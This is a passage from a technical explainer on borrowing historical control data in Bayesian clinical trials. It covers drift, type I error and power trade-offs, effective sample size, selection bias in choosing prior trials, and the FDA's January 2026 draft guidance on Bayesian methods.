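The correction reduces precision because drug A's rise is itself uncertain. Suppose each group has 100 patients per half and, for simplicity, each observed rate has the variance it would have at a true rate of 25%, which is 18.75 squared percentage points. The corrected prediction combines three such rates, so its variance is three times as large, and the 100 earlier controls provide about as much information as 33 concurrent ones. If drug A had left before drug B entered, and no other arm spanned both halves, we could not use the early controls without assuming something about the trend.

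A prior on the trend supplies such an assumption. The table compares the options when the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The last column gives the average error in the estimated control rate if the true rate has risen by 10 points.

| Treatment of the earlier controls | Concurrent patients they are worth | Standard deviation of the estimated control rate, in points | Average error after a 10-point rise |
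|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Correct them using drug A | 33 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Discount them using the prior alone | 43 | 3.6 | −3.0 |
| Use both drug A and the prior | 56 | 3.5 | −2.1 |
| Pool them fully | 100 | 3.1 | −5.0 |

The 43 patients in the third row match the number Pocock's formula gives for a typical drift of 5 points. Adding drug A's data both increases the amount borrowed and reduces the error, which no choice of discount can do alone.

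The second row corresponds to the usual non-Bayesian adjustment, which gives each period its own effect. The time machine is closer to the fourth row, except that it estimates the typical drift instead of fixing it at 5 points. Saville and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with a linear trend. The time machine had more power and kept the type I error rate approximately at its intended level. The arithmetic above suggests that the rate was not exactly at that level because smoothing pulls the estimated trend towards zero and leaves part of a steady rise uncorrected.

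#### When the correction fails

Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022) point out in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* that the time machine and a competing method based on network meta-analysis both estimate the trend from all the arms and use it to correct the earlier controls. Both methods therefore depend on the trend being the same in every arm. Suppose that a new supportive treatment raises the response rate of control patients by 10 points but adds nothing for patients on drug A, who already get the same benefit from their drug. Drug A's response rate then stays flat, the analysis finds no trend in that arm, and the earlier controls remain 10 points too low. Adding more patients on drug A would make the correction more precise without removing the error.

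*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of the methods, notes that adjustment by period is valid only if the trends are equal across arms on the model's scale. For example, suppose the early control rate was 10% and drug A's rate later rose from 30% to 50%. If the trend adds the same number of percentage points to every arm, the corrected control rate is 30%. If it adds the same amount to every arm's log-odds, the corrected rate is 21%. With few concurrent controls, the data may not show which is right, and the 9-point gap could be as large as the drug effect under study.

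Berry Consultants also cautions that the method has limits in diseases that change quickly. COVID-19 is one such disease, and Saville's talk *The Bayesian Time Machine* (2023) uses PRINCIPLE, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, as its example of adjusting for time. In an epidemic, a new variant or a vaccination campaign can change both the patients and their outcomes within weeks. A model that smooths across periods will tend to blur such a sudden change. If the change affects the arms differently, the overlap between the arms can't correct for it.

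## What borrowing gains and what it costs

Nobody knows the true control rate in a new trial, so planners judge a borrowing design by calculating how it would perform at every rate the trial might have. They usually plot the type I error rate, bias, mean squared error and power against drift. Bias is the average error of an estimate. Mean squared error is the average squared error, which equals the variance plus the squared bias. Power is the probability of declaring an effect when the treatment works.

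### Gains and losses at each level of drift

Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014), in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, compared six designs for a trial with 200 treated patients and 200 controls. In an earlier trial, 65 of 100 control patients had responded. One design ignores these patients and another pools them with the new controls. A third drops the new controls and tests the treated patients against a fixed rate of 65%, as if that rate were known exactly. The other three are test-then-pool, a power prior and a hierarchical model. The historical result stays fixed, so drift here means the difference between the new trial's true control rate and the observed 65%.

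A short calculation shows the trade-off for the estimated control rate. Let *s* be the share of the estimate that comes from the historical rate, *d* the drift, and *v* the variance of the rate observed in the new controls. The bias is s × d, and

mean squared error = (1 − s)² × v + s² × d²

Without borrowing, the mean squared error is *v*. Borrowing therefore improves the estimate only if d² is less than v × (2 − s)/s. With 200 new controls and a rate near 65%, the square root of *v* is 3.4 percentage points.

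| Share of the estimate from history | Fall in mean squared error with no drift | Drift at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 14.7 points |
| 33% (pooling) | 56% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 75% | 5.8 points |
| 100% (no new controls) | 100% | 3.4 points |

Stronger borrowing gains more, but over a narrower range of drift. Viele and colleagues report that pooling reduces the mean squared error when the true control rate is between 58% and 73%, which agrees with the second row to within one percentage point.

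If drift means that the new controls do better than the historical ones, borrowing makes the drug look better than it is. If the new controls do worse, borrowing hides part of a real benefit. The next table gives approximate figures for the same trial, with power calculated for a drug that adds 12 points to the response rate. Without borrowing, the type I error rate is about 2% in every row.

| True control rate now | Type I error, pooling | Type I error, no new controls | Power, no borrowing | Power, pooling | Power, no new controls |
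|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 66% | 46% | 8% |
| 60% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| 65% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 72% | 82% | 96% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 29% | 77% | 94% | over 99% |
| 75% | 8.6% | 86% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |

When the control rate is still 65%, pooling lowers both error rates because it gives the trial a more precise estimate of the control rate. If the controls improve by 5 points, the type I error rate rises to 3.6% with pooling and to 29% in the trial with no new controls.

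Dynamic methods keep most of the gain in power when there is no drift. In *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) simulated trials with 20 patients per arm and a historical prior worth 10 controls. With no drift, power was 80.0% without borrowing, 88.3% with the full prior, 86.8% with a robust mixture and 87.8% with an empirical Bayes power prior. As drift grows, the type I error rate of the two dynamic methods first rises, then falls as the conflict becomes visible in the data. With the empirical Bayes power prior, the rate returns to its level without borrowing. With the robust mixture, whose vague component is worth one patient and is centred on the historical mean, the rate rises again when drift is large and can reach 100%.

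### Why extra power has a price

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that a dynamic method cannot avoid the trade-off by borrowing when the history is right and stopping when it is wrong, if the type I error rate must stay within its limit at every possible parameter value. The proof relies on a uniformly most powerful test, which exists for many simple trials and has the highest power at every true effect among all tests with the same limit on type I error.

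1. The historical data are already fixed when the new trial starts.
2. Any borrowing rule, however complicated, therefore amounts to a list of new results that count as success.
3. If that list keeps the type I error rate within the limit, the rule is one of the tests that the uniformly most powerful test was already compared with.
4. Its power therefore can't be higher.

The simplest case is a single-arm trial whose outcome is normally distributed with a variance of 1. We observe 100 patients and use a prior centred on an effect of 0.2 that carries as much information as 20 patients. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a positive effect exceeds 0.975.

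If the new patients' mean is *x*, the posterior mean is (100x + 20 × 0.2)/120 and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√120, or 0.091. The trial succeeds if the posterior mean exceeds 1.96/√120, or 0.179, so *x* must exceed 0.175. Without the prior, *x* would have to exceed 0.196.

Lowering this requirement raises the type I error rate from 2.5% to 4.0% and, at a true effect of 0.3, raises power from 85% to 89.5%. But an ordinary test at the 4.0% level also succeeds when *x* exceeds 0.175, so it has the same power without any historical data. To restore the 2.5% error rate, we would have to demand a posterior probability of 0.984, which moves the requirement on *x* back to 0.196 and the power back to 85%.

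This argument also applies to dynamic borrowing. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues work through a trial of 40 children that tests whether a drug's response rate exceeds 20%. In an earlier trial of the same drug, 12 of 40 adults responded. Without borrowing, the children's trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond. The threshold falls to 12 with a robust mixture, a hierarchical model or a fixed power prior that keeps half the adult information, and to 11 with an empirical Bayes power prior.

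| Responders needed among 40 | Type I error rate | Power if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 | 16.1% | 69% |

Three quite different methods lead to the same rule in the middle row, and a planner who had never heard of the adult trial could also have chosen it. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) recommends setting the test without borrowing to the same type I error rate as the borrowing design before comparing their power. Many simulation studies instead compare a borrowing design with an error rate of 8% to an ordinary test at 5%, and so attribute to the historical data power that comes from the higher error rate.

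The result has partial exceptions. If the historical data were still random and came from the same distribution as the new data, borrowing could raise power under strict control of type I error, but the two data sets would then in effect be one trial. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) describes another partial exception in basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once. No single test is best for every pattern of effects across the diseases, so planners can choose the patterns they care about and tune the borrowing to those. Most borrowing methods still need adjustment to control type I error.

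In a two-arm trial, strict control has to hold at every control rate as well as at every effect. The earlier table shows that pooling has better error rates at a control rate of 65%, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because pooling breaks the 2.5% limit at 70%.

### Averaging errors over plausible values

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that planners who want to use relevant outside data must give up strict control of the error rate and judge the design by another measure. They don't conclude that trials should stop borrowing. The US regulator also recognises that strict control can remove the benefit of borrowing. The new trial has only one true control rate, so if the history is reliable, borrowing lowers the trial's actual risk of error, whatever the risk would be at rates that nobody expects. Viele and colleagues make a similar point about their drift curves. If several large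 and relevant trials all had control rates near 65%, the error rate at a true rate of 90% has little bearing on the risk in the next trial.

The alternative is to average the error rates over plausible parameter values, weighted by a design prior. This prior describes the values the planners expect, and it can differ from the prior they use in the analysis. *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing* (Golchi and Morita, 2026) divides the design prior into the part where the treatment has no relevant effect and the part where it does. Averaging the probability of success over the first part gives a Bayesian type I error rate, and averaging it over the second gives Bayesian power.

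We can apply this to the one-arm trial, with the historical prior as the design prior. About 81% of that prior is above zero. Borrowing raises the averaged type I error rate from 0.5% to 0.9% and the averaged power from 62% to 66%. The 0.9% is well below the 4.0% calculated earlier because the 4.0% applies to an effect of exactly zero, and most of the useless treatments in this prior are harmful. If the prior is right, only about 0.3% of the trial's successes with borrowing would be false.

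The argument is stronger for a two-arm trial that borrows only controls. Calderazzo and colleagues use a measure that Best and colleagues proposed in 2025, which keeps the treatment effect at zero and averages the type I error rate over the control mean. With 100 patients per arm and a prior worth 50 controls, the averaged error rate is 2.5% with or without borrowing. Borrowing raises averaged power at an effect of 0.4 standard deviations from 80.7% to 87.3%. Power rises without an increase in the averaged error rate because, on this measure, the new control mean comes from the historical prior, so its uncertainty is exactly what the analysis assumes.

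The main weakness of the averaged type I error rate is that it assumes the prior is correct. Suppose the control mean in the same trial drifts by a further amount that the prior doesn't allow for, with a standard deviation of 0.2 (about 9 percentage points for a response rate near 25%). The averaged type I error rate then rises from 2.5% to 4.1%. A planner who uses the historical prior both to analyse the data and to judge the design would not see this increase. A useful check is to repeat the calculation with a design prior that has more drift than the analysis prior.

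Averaging is therefore a better standard than the worst case when several relevant trials provide good evidence about drift. With only one old trial, the design prior depends mostly on judgement, and the average is no more reliable than that judgement. The drift curve is still worth reporting because readers who disagree with the planners can apply their own weights to it.

Planners can also state how serious each kind of error would be. Calderazzo and colleagues note that a significance level implies a ratio between the two. In their framework, a level of 2.5% is optimal if a false positive is 39 times as serious as a missed effect. Few people would defend that ratio for both a common headache and a fatal childhood disease, so a higher false positive rate may be reasonable where patients have no alternative. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* adds the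 condition that planners should quantify any such increase by calculation or simulation.

### Limiting the inflation

In some designs, the type I error rate has no upper limit below 100%. For example, in a two-arm trial with a single normal prior for the controls, the rate approaches 100% as the new control mean moves further above the historical one. Calderazzo and colleagues propose a way to borrow that sets an upper limit in advance.

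For any observed control mean, an ordinary significance test at some level would make the same decision as the Bayesian analysis with full borrowing. In this method, the planners set a lower and an upper limit for that level, for example 1% and 7.5%. If the equivalent level falls between the limits, the analysis borrows fully. If not, it applies the ordinary test at the nearer limit.

The following table applies these limits to a trial with 20 patients per arm and a prior worth 10 controls.

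| New control mean minus historical mean, in standard deviations | Equivalent level with full borrowing | Level used |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| +0.5 | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| +1 | 23.1% | 7.5% |

The test never uses a level above 7.5%, so its type I error rate can't exceed 7.5% at any control mean. The lower limit protects power when the new controls do worse than the old ones. Each level in the table applies to one observed control mean, not to the whole design. With no drift, the whole design has a type I error rate of 1.8%, and its power is 87.9%, almost the same as with full borrowing.

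An ordinary test at the 7.5% level would have even higher power, about 91.5%. But its error rate would be 7.5% whether or not the control rate had drifted, whereas the capped design's error rate reaches 7.5% only if there has been drift. The choice between them depends on how likely the planners think a large drift is.

The capped design still borrows a little even when the conflict is extreme. A second version returns gradually to the ordinary 2.5% test and discards the history once the difference passes a chosen size, such as four predictive standard deviations. Both versions still require judgement, and Calderazzo and colleagues suggest that sponsors and regulators should agree on the limits. But a limit of 7.5% on false positives is probably easier to discuss than a mixture weight or a power parameter.

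### Measuring how much a trial borrowed

A prior's effective sample size (ESS) describes how much planners expect to borrow, but with a dynamic method the amount actually borrowed depends on the results. That amount can be measured by subtracting the number of new patients from the posterior's ESS. Some statisticians call the difference the effective historical sample size.

We can calculate it for the invented trial with 100 historical controls, 20 new ones and a robust mixture with a weight of 0.8 on the history. For the table, we match a single beta distribution to the posterior, take its ESS and subtract the 20 new controls. Matching a single beta distribution is the simpler of the ESS methods used for the MAP prior.

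| Responders among 20 | Effective historical sample size |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 11 | −9 |

The last figure is negative because the conflict makes the posterior wider than it would be with the new patients alone. With 9 responders, the history adds the equivalent of only 3 patients, yet it lowers the estimated rate from 0.455 to 0.328. The effective historical sample size measures precision, so it can be small even when the history changes the estimate a lot. A report should therefore also give the estimate without borrowing.

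The result also depends on how we calculate the ESS. The expected local-information-ratio method, which gave 35.5 patients for the ankylosing spondylitis prior, uses the shape of the whole distribution instead of its variance. At each possible value of the parameter θ, it measures how sharply the logarithm of the density p(θ) curves downwards, then divides by I(θ), the information from one patient:

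ESS = average over p(θ) of [ −(d²/dθ²) log p(θ) ] / I(θ)

Because the method satisfies the consistency requirement described earlier, the amount borrowed, averaged over the results that the prior predicts, equals the prior's ESS. For a Beta(a, b) prior, this average is exactly a + b, the usual count. The amount borrowed in any single trial can be well above or below the average.

When an analysis borrows from several historical trials, the total amount borrowed doesn't show which of them contributed. The scoping review *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) distinguishes conflict between the new controls and the historical trials as a group from conflict with particular trials. In its two case studies, methods that estimated broadly similar treatment effects differed in how much they borrowed and from which trials.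 A large total sometimes came from a few compatible trials, with little borrowed from the rest.

Some methods provide their own measure for each historical trial. A power prior with separate powers gives each trial a weight. A multisource exchangeability model, which averages over different assumptions about which trials match the new one, gives the probability that each trial is exchangeable with the new controls. Methods that sort trials into clusters give the probability that a historical trial and the new controls belong to the same cluster. These numbers mean different things, so a weight of 0.6 from one method isn't comparable with a probability of 0.6 from another. Ohigashi and colleagues recommend reporting the overall amount borrowed alongside the treatment effect, as well as each source's contribution where the method provides it.

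### Choosing the history after seeing its results

All these calculations assume that planners chose the historical trials without regard to their results. But planners can often read the results before they write the protocol. If three earlier trials had control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, someone could find a plausible reason to exclude the third, such as its age or a slightly different patient population. The average historical rate would then fall from 20% to 17.5%, and any new drug would look better.

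Chiam, König and Posch (2025) simulated the consequences in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls*. Their main example has eight historical trials with 30 controls each and a new trial with 60 patients, split equally between drug and control. The true control rates, including the new trial's, come from the same distribution around 20%, with a between-trial standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale. A useful drug raises the rate by 20 percentage points. The analysis uses a robust MAP prior with a 10% weight on the vague component and requires a posterior probability above 97.5%. They simulated each scenario 10,000 times, with new historical data in every run.

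The selection rules range from using all eight trials to choosing the subset that gives the new trial the best chance of success. The last column repeats the simulation with historical control rates that rise steadily from about 14% in the earliest trial towards 20%.

| Historical trials used | Type I error rate | Power | Bias in the effect, in points | Type I error rate with a time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
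| None | 2.2% | 39.1% | −1.2 | 2.2% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 52.8% | +0.4 | 4.0% |
| Seven, dropping one at random | 2.6% | 52.2% | +0.4 | 4.0% |
| Seven, dropping the highest rate | 3.5% | 56.8% | +1.2 | 5.3% |
| Only those with rates up to 20% | 5.3% | 61.4% | +2.7 | 6.5% |
| The subset with the best chance of success | 6.2% | 60.3% | +3.0 | 7.3% |

Using all eight trials raises power by almost 14 points and hardly changes the type I error rate. Dropping the trial with the highest control rate adds another 4 points of power but raises the error rate by about a third. The most aggressive rule has more than twice the error rate of using all the trials. It also has slightly less power than the 20% cut-off, because the trials it selects often disagree with the new controls and the robust prior then gives them less weight.

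These error rates are already averages over the historical and new data, so averaging doesn't protect against selection. The original eight trials were exchangeable with the new one, but those that remain after selection are not, and the usual formulas don't account for the removed trials.

Selection can also make the historical data look more trustworthy. Dropping the trial with the highest rate makes the remaining trials more alike, which lowers the estimated between-trial variation and raises the prior's ESS. Chiam and colleagues found a higher ESS after dropping that trial than after dropping one at random, although both left seven trials. A reviewer who sees only the selected trials might conclude that their similarity justifies more borrowing.

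A larger new trial reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 250 patients per arm and a smaller drug effect, the type I error rate was 2.8% with all eight historical trials and 4.4% with the most favourable subset. The inflation gets worse with more historical trials to choose from, particularly if they are small, because there are more ways to select an extreme set.

Chiam and colleagues also applied the rules to the secukinumab trial, counting 14 responders among 24 treated patients and 1 among 6 on placebo. The estimated benefit was 33.5 percentage points with all eight historical trials and 32.7 points with none. The rule that maximised the chance of success kept only one historical trial and gave an estimate of 44.4 points. This was the most biased analysis, but it had the narrowest 95% interval, 22.3 to 64.0 points, compared with 9.0 to 56.1 points when all eight trials were used.

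The best protection would be to choose the historical trials before anyone knows their results, but that is rarely possible with published data. Chiam and colleagues recommend considering every potentially eligible trial and documenting the reason for each exclusion. A rule that limits planners' choices also helps. One such rule requires planners who exclude a trial to exclude all earlier ones too. It reduced the bias in the simulations but left fewer trials to borrow from. Where exclusions are unavoidable, analysts can add an imaginary historical trial and calculate what control rate it would need to reverse the conclusion. If an ordinary rate would be enough, the new trial's success may depend on which historical results the planners left out.

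## What drug regulators accept

A sponsor, meaning the company or institution that runs a trial and seeks approval for a drug, has to persuade a regulator that its borrowing is sound. The most detailed official terms so far are in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, published in January 2026. The guidance covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis, and most of its detail concerns borrowing.

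The draft does not bind FDA or sponsors, and a final version would not either. It would only state the agency's current thinking, and sponsors could use any other approach that satisfies the law. FDA's notice in the Federal Register asked for comments by 13 March 2026, and the agency had not issued a final version by early October.

Under the draft, a sponsor can therefore borrow only if FDA agrees to it for that sponsor's specific protocol, and FDA advises sponsors to begin that discussion early. According to FDA, sponsors have proposed informative priors, which carry outside information, mostly for trials in paediatrics and rare diseases. It will consider other areas case by case.

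Both phrases worry industry. Viele points out that the remark about paediatrics and rare diseases could be either a statement of historical fact or a recommendation, and that sponsors usually take "case by case" to mean no by default. He argues that common diseases often have more and better randomised trials to borrow from. The calculations for the MAP prior support his argument, because it takes several trials to estimate how much control rates vary, and a rare disease may have only one or two. Evidence about drift is therefore often weakest in small patient populations, where borrowing is needed most.

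### What counts as success

A conventional trial succeeds if its result would be rare under a useless drug, with a one-sided type I error rate of at most 2.5%. For a Bayesian analysis, FDA describes a criterion of the form

Pr(d > a) > c

Here *d* is the true size of the treatment effect, *a* is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and *c* is the threshold that the posterior probability must exceed. The agency describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*.

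1. **Calibrate to the type I error rate.** The sponsor sets *a* to zero for a trial of superiority and picks *c* so that the error rate stays within 2.5%. In a simple trial with a noninformative prior, *c* is about 0.975. Complex designs need simulation. FDA considers this suitable when the sponsor uses Bayesian methods to run an adaptive trial and not to combine sources of evidence.
2. **Read the posterior directly.** If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, a posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works leaves a probability of 0.02 that it doesn't. The sponsor and the agency decide whether 0.02 is small enough.
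3. **Weigh the consequences.** The threshold can depend on the drug's risks, the seriousness of the disease and the harm from each kind of wrong decision.

The threshold for approval can be calculated from the relative harm of the two possible errors. If approving a useless drug does *L* times as much harm as rejecting a useful one, approval has the lower expected harm when the probability of benefit is above L/(L + 1). The threshold is 97.5% if *L* is 39 and 80% if *L* is 4. The secukinumab trial's threshold of 95% corresponds to an *L* of 19.

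Viele doubts that anyone can interpret a posterior directly without weighing consequences, since whether a 2% chance of failure is acceptable depends on how bad failure would be. He also asks how the agency will treat two sponsors alike when experts disagree about priors, and how a sponsor can be sure that a prior agreed with one reviewer will still be accepted if the reviewer changes.

The term "false positive" also has a different meaning in a Bayesian analysis. The type I error rate is the share of ineffective drugs that succeed in their trials, while a Bayesian false positive rate is the share of successful drugs that don't work. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials with 80% power and a 2.5% type I error rate. If 50 of them work, we expect 40 true successes and 1.25 false ones, so 3% of the successes are false. If only 10 work, we expect 8 true successes and 2.25 false ones from the same trials,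 so 22% are false.

If FDA and the sponsor agree that a trial does not need to be calibrated to type I error, the sponsor calculates such quantities by averaging over a design prior. The agency expects several design priors, some pessimistic, so that reviewers can see how the trial behaves when the analysis prior is wrong. Viele thinks of each design prior as the opinion of someone the trial should convince. The range has to be plausible, and he sees no need to cover impossibly optimistic opinions about a drug.

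### Why FDA discourages one use of the type I error rate

Some statisticians measure a prior's influence by how far it raises the type I error rate above 2.5%. The FDA recommends against this for two reasons. First, a prior from successful earlier trials already assumes that the drug has some effect, so it is inconsistent to judge the prior by the error rate when the drug has none. Second, a dynamic method borrows less when the new data conflict with the prior, so the error rate at zero effect gives an incomplete picture of the prior's influence.

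The argument from inconsistency is much weaker when a trial borrows only controls, because a prior on the placebo rate contains no assumption about whether the drug works. The danger is drift between the historical and current controls, and a plot of the type I error rate against drift shows its effect. The argument about dynamic methods holds when the historical and current data conflict strongly, but under moderate conflict a robust mixture prior can still shift the estimate considerably.

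FDA still asks sponsors to simulate a broad range of true effects, including no effect in the new population, and to discuss the results when they justify the prior. But it no longer requires the error rate to stay below 2.5% in every scenario.

*FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a March 2026 commentary by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek in the medical journal *JAMA*, calls this a major break from the past. It supports the change, and also supports keeping type I error control for noninformative priors, where a Bayesian analysis behaves much like a conventional one. Viele's account of earlier practice makes the break look smaller. He reports that the agency typically allowed some inflation of type I error when a trial borrowed old data, and that the amount depended on the disease, the quality and relevance of the data, and negotiation with the sponsor.

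### Reporting how much the prior contributes

FDA lists two alternatives to type I error, the estimate that the prior alone would give and the effective sample size (ESS). Sponsors should report the ESS over the whole plausible range of results, with its mean and maximum. A dynamic prior's contribution depends on the results, so the agency also wants sponsors to recalculate it after the trial.

FDA suggests comparing the ESS with the size of the new trial or with the total amount of information. The prior's share depends on which patients we count. The secukinumab trial had 30 patients and a placebo prior with an ESS of 43, so the prior supplied 43/73, or 59%, of the total. But the prior concerned only placebo, and it supplied 88% of the information about the control rate. A sponsor that borrows controls should report the prior's share of the information about the control arm, because its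 share of the whole trial understates the borrowing.

### Which earlier data qualify

FDA asks sponsors to assess each source on five points: the quality and reliability of the data, pre-specification, relevance to the regulatory question, the design of the earlier study, and whether individual patient data are available. Relevance covers the patients, the outcome measure, the treatment conditions, the age of the data and any changes in standard care.

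Most of this list answers the problems that Pocock described with historical controls half a century ago.

| Problem with earlier controls | What FDA asks about |
|---|---|
| No one chose the earlier patients by the new trial's entry criteria | Similar populations, and patient-level data that allow adjustment |
| Analysts drop some patients from the new trial but none from the old records | The same definition of the effect, and the same handling of missing data and of events such as stopping treatment |
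| Patients in a trial get closer attention than patients in routine care | Similar treatment conditions and the same methods of assessment |
| Old records are poor or lack important factors | Adequate quality and reliability for the decision |
| Care improves over time | Recent data, and no important change in standard care |

The sponsor should write down the rules for which sources to include before starting the search. FDA says it can sometimes help to choose the borrowing method before anyone on the team knows the results of the trials whose data will be borrowed.

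On study design, FDA ranks earlier randomised comparisons above data on a single treatment, and gives historical controls as an example of the latter. A small example shows why. Suppose that in an old trial 25% of control patients and 40% of treated patients responded, a benefit of 15 points. Care then improves and adds 10 points to both groups, so the rates in a new trial are 35% and 50%. The benefit is still 15 points, but comparing the new treated rate with the old control rate would make it appear to be 25. Any change common to both groups cancels out of a borrowed treatment effect, but is counted in full in the apparent benefit when only the control rate is borrowed. A borrowed treatment effect would still be wrong if the drug works differently in the new patients, and FDA asks sponsors to consider that possibility even when they borrow randomised comparisons.

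In the *Guidance Recap Podcast*, FDA statistician James Travis says that data used to support approval should ideally be comparable in quality to data from a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. The agency has nevertheless accepted borrowing from a phase 2 trial, the smaller stage before that. Viele agrees that patient-level data are valuable but warns against excluding a study only because it lacks them, since it may be more recent than the studies that have them.

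He also questions how much attention exchangeability deserves. No one can prove that studies are exchangeable, and he thinks the benefit of borrowing depends on how close their true rates are. He would rather borrow from studies with a small systematic difference than from fully exchangeable studies whose rates vary widely. The formulas for drift support this preference. Drift in a known direction breaks exchangeability, but a steady bias of 2 points does less harm than an unpredictable difference that is typically 10 points.

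FDA's draft is compatible with this view, since it lets sponsors who suspect a bias, or have reliable evidence of its size, include it in the model as an extra parameter. The childhood-cancer comparisons by Moroz and colleagues, in which control groups tended to do better than planners expected, could inform that parameter. Because the differences varied so widely between comparisons, the parameter would need a wide prior.

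### The duty to include unfavourable studies

A sponsor that selects its own history has an incentive to leave out unfavourable trials. FDA therefore wants a thorough evaluation of all relevant evidence, including evidence that casts doubt on the drug. The protocol should describe every source in the prior, list every source the sponsor excluded and why, and explain what the sponsor did to prevent selective use. Travis says in the podcast that sponsors should not exclude information that gives reason to doubt the effect. Reviewers need the list of exclusions because removing an unfavourable trial can make the remaining ones look more consistent, as Chiam and colleagues showed.

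Selection can also happen without bad intentions. Viele describes a sponsor that finds one promising subgroup in its earlier data, runs a new trial in that subgroup, and uses the same earlier data as the prior. The earlier result helped choose the subgroup, so it is probably too favourable. Suppose the old trial had ten equally large subgroups with the same true benefit, and each subgroup's estimate had a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates would exceed the true benefit by about 7.7 points on average. The sponsor would have to discount the subgroup's result before using it as a prior, even if the old trial was flawless. FDA similarly warns that reanalysing completed studies risks fitting the analysis to results that were high by chance.

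The draft also describes sceptical priors, which treat large benefits as unlikely and might suit a field where several similar drugs have failed. Viele finds it hard to imagine a sponsor choosing one, or the agency requiring one from a sponsor that proposes a conventional analysis. Such failures are more likely to enter a prior through the duty to include unfavourable studies.

Gelman and colleagues also worry that sponsors will use a favourable prior to introduce optimistic assumptions. They propose that the sponsor should state the prior clearly and that readers and reviewers should be able to assess its influence on the result. These rules make a prior easier to criticise, but a sponsor could follow them and still build the prior from only the two best of eight trials, so they work only if the sponsor also reports what it left out. Gelman and colleagues add that the model for the new data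 deserves as much scrutiny as the prior, and that the parties must agree on success criteria in advance.

### Discounting and tipping points

FDA does not endorse a particular method of discounting. It describes power priors with a fixed weight, commensurate priors, mixtures, hierarchical models and elastic priors, and warns that elastic priors are so flexible that it may be hard to justify any one function. The agency notes that sponsors often choose dynamic methods because these have less bias and smaller errors when the historical and current data conflict, but these methods also have more parameters to justify. A sponsor may ask experts to help choose how much to borrow, after consulting FDA about the process.

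Borrowed data usually has to be discounted, as trials in children show. Adult trials of an approved drug are often so large that their results alone would meet the success criterion for the children's trial. If the adult data counted at full weight, the children's trial would succeed almost whatever it found, and there would be little reason to run it. FDA therefore suggests a prior centred on a benefit like the one in adults but with much more uncertainty.

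Because no one knows the right discount, FDA asks for sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors, including some that borrow more and some that borrow less. A tipping-point analysis goes further and finds the amount of borrowing at which the conclusion changes. Viele reports using such analyses and notes that a result may hold with no borrowing at all. The secukinumab trial, for example, would have succeeded without the historical data.

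This hypothetical example shows how to calculate a tipping point. Adult trials have estimated a drug's benefit at 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. A small trial in children has a standard error of 7 and succeeds if the posterior probability of any benefit exceeds 97.5%. The prior is a robust mixture that gives weight *w* to the adult result and weight 1 − *w* to a vague normal component with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30.

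Suppose that the children's trial finds a benefit of 9 points.

1. Under the adult component, the posterior probability of a benefit is over 99.99%. Under the vague component, it is 89.5%.
2. For the mixture of the two to reach 97.5%, the adult component needs a posterior weight of 0.76, which is odds of 3.2 to 1.
3. The adult component gave the observed result 3.9 times as much probability density as the vague one did, so updating multiplies its odds by 3.9.
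4. The prior odds must therefore be at least 3.2/3.9, or 0.82, which is a *w* of 0.45.

| Benefit observed in children, in points | Probability of benefit with no adult data | Smallest w at which the trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95.2% | 0.17 |
| 9 | 89.5% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 79.8% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 66.2% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.94 |

FDA interprets a mixture weight as the probability that the source applies, so reviewers can judge whether the weights in the third column are plausible. If the children's trial finds a 9-point benefit, they can ask whether there is at least a 45% chance that the adult results apply to children. Many clinicians would accept that for a disease that behaves similarly in adults and children. The last row shows why the agency is cautious, since a sponsor that set *w* at 0.95 would succeed even if the drug showed no benefit in children.

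The tipping point has the same weakness as *w* itself. Widening the vague component's standard deviation from 30 to 300 lowers the tipping point for a 9-point benefit from 0.45 to 0.08, even though the patients and the adult trials are the same. A reviewer who saw only the 0.08 would think the result hardly depended on the adult data. The report should state the vague component next to the tipping point, and clinicians should judge which weights are plausible before they know which weight the sponsor needs.

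### Decisions and proposals so far

FDA's examples differ in what the sponsor borrowed and in how much depended on it. For historical controls, the most important difference is whether the sponsor borrowed a control rate or a treatment effect.

| Case | Source of the borrowed data | What the sponsor borrowed | Role and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBYOTA, for recurrent *C. difficile* infection | A placebo-controlled phase 2 trial of the same product | Results of a randomised comparison, and so evidence on the treatment effect | Primary analysis of the phase 3 trial; approved in 2022 |
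| Empagliflozin and linagliptin, for type 2 diabetes in children | Adult trials of the same drugs | The response to the drug | Supportive analyses |
| A drug for epilepsy with myoclonic-atonic seizures | Trials of the same drug in other types of epilepsy | The treatment effect | Primary analysis; proposed |
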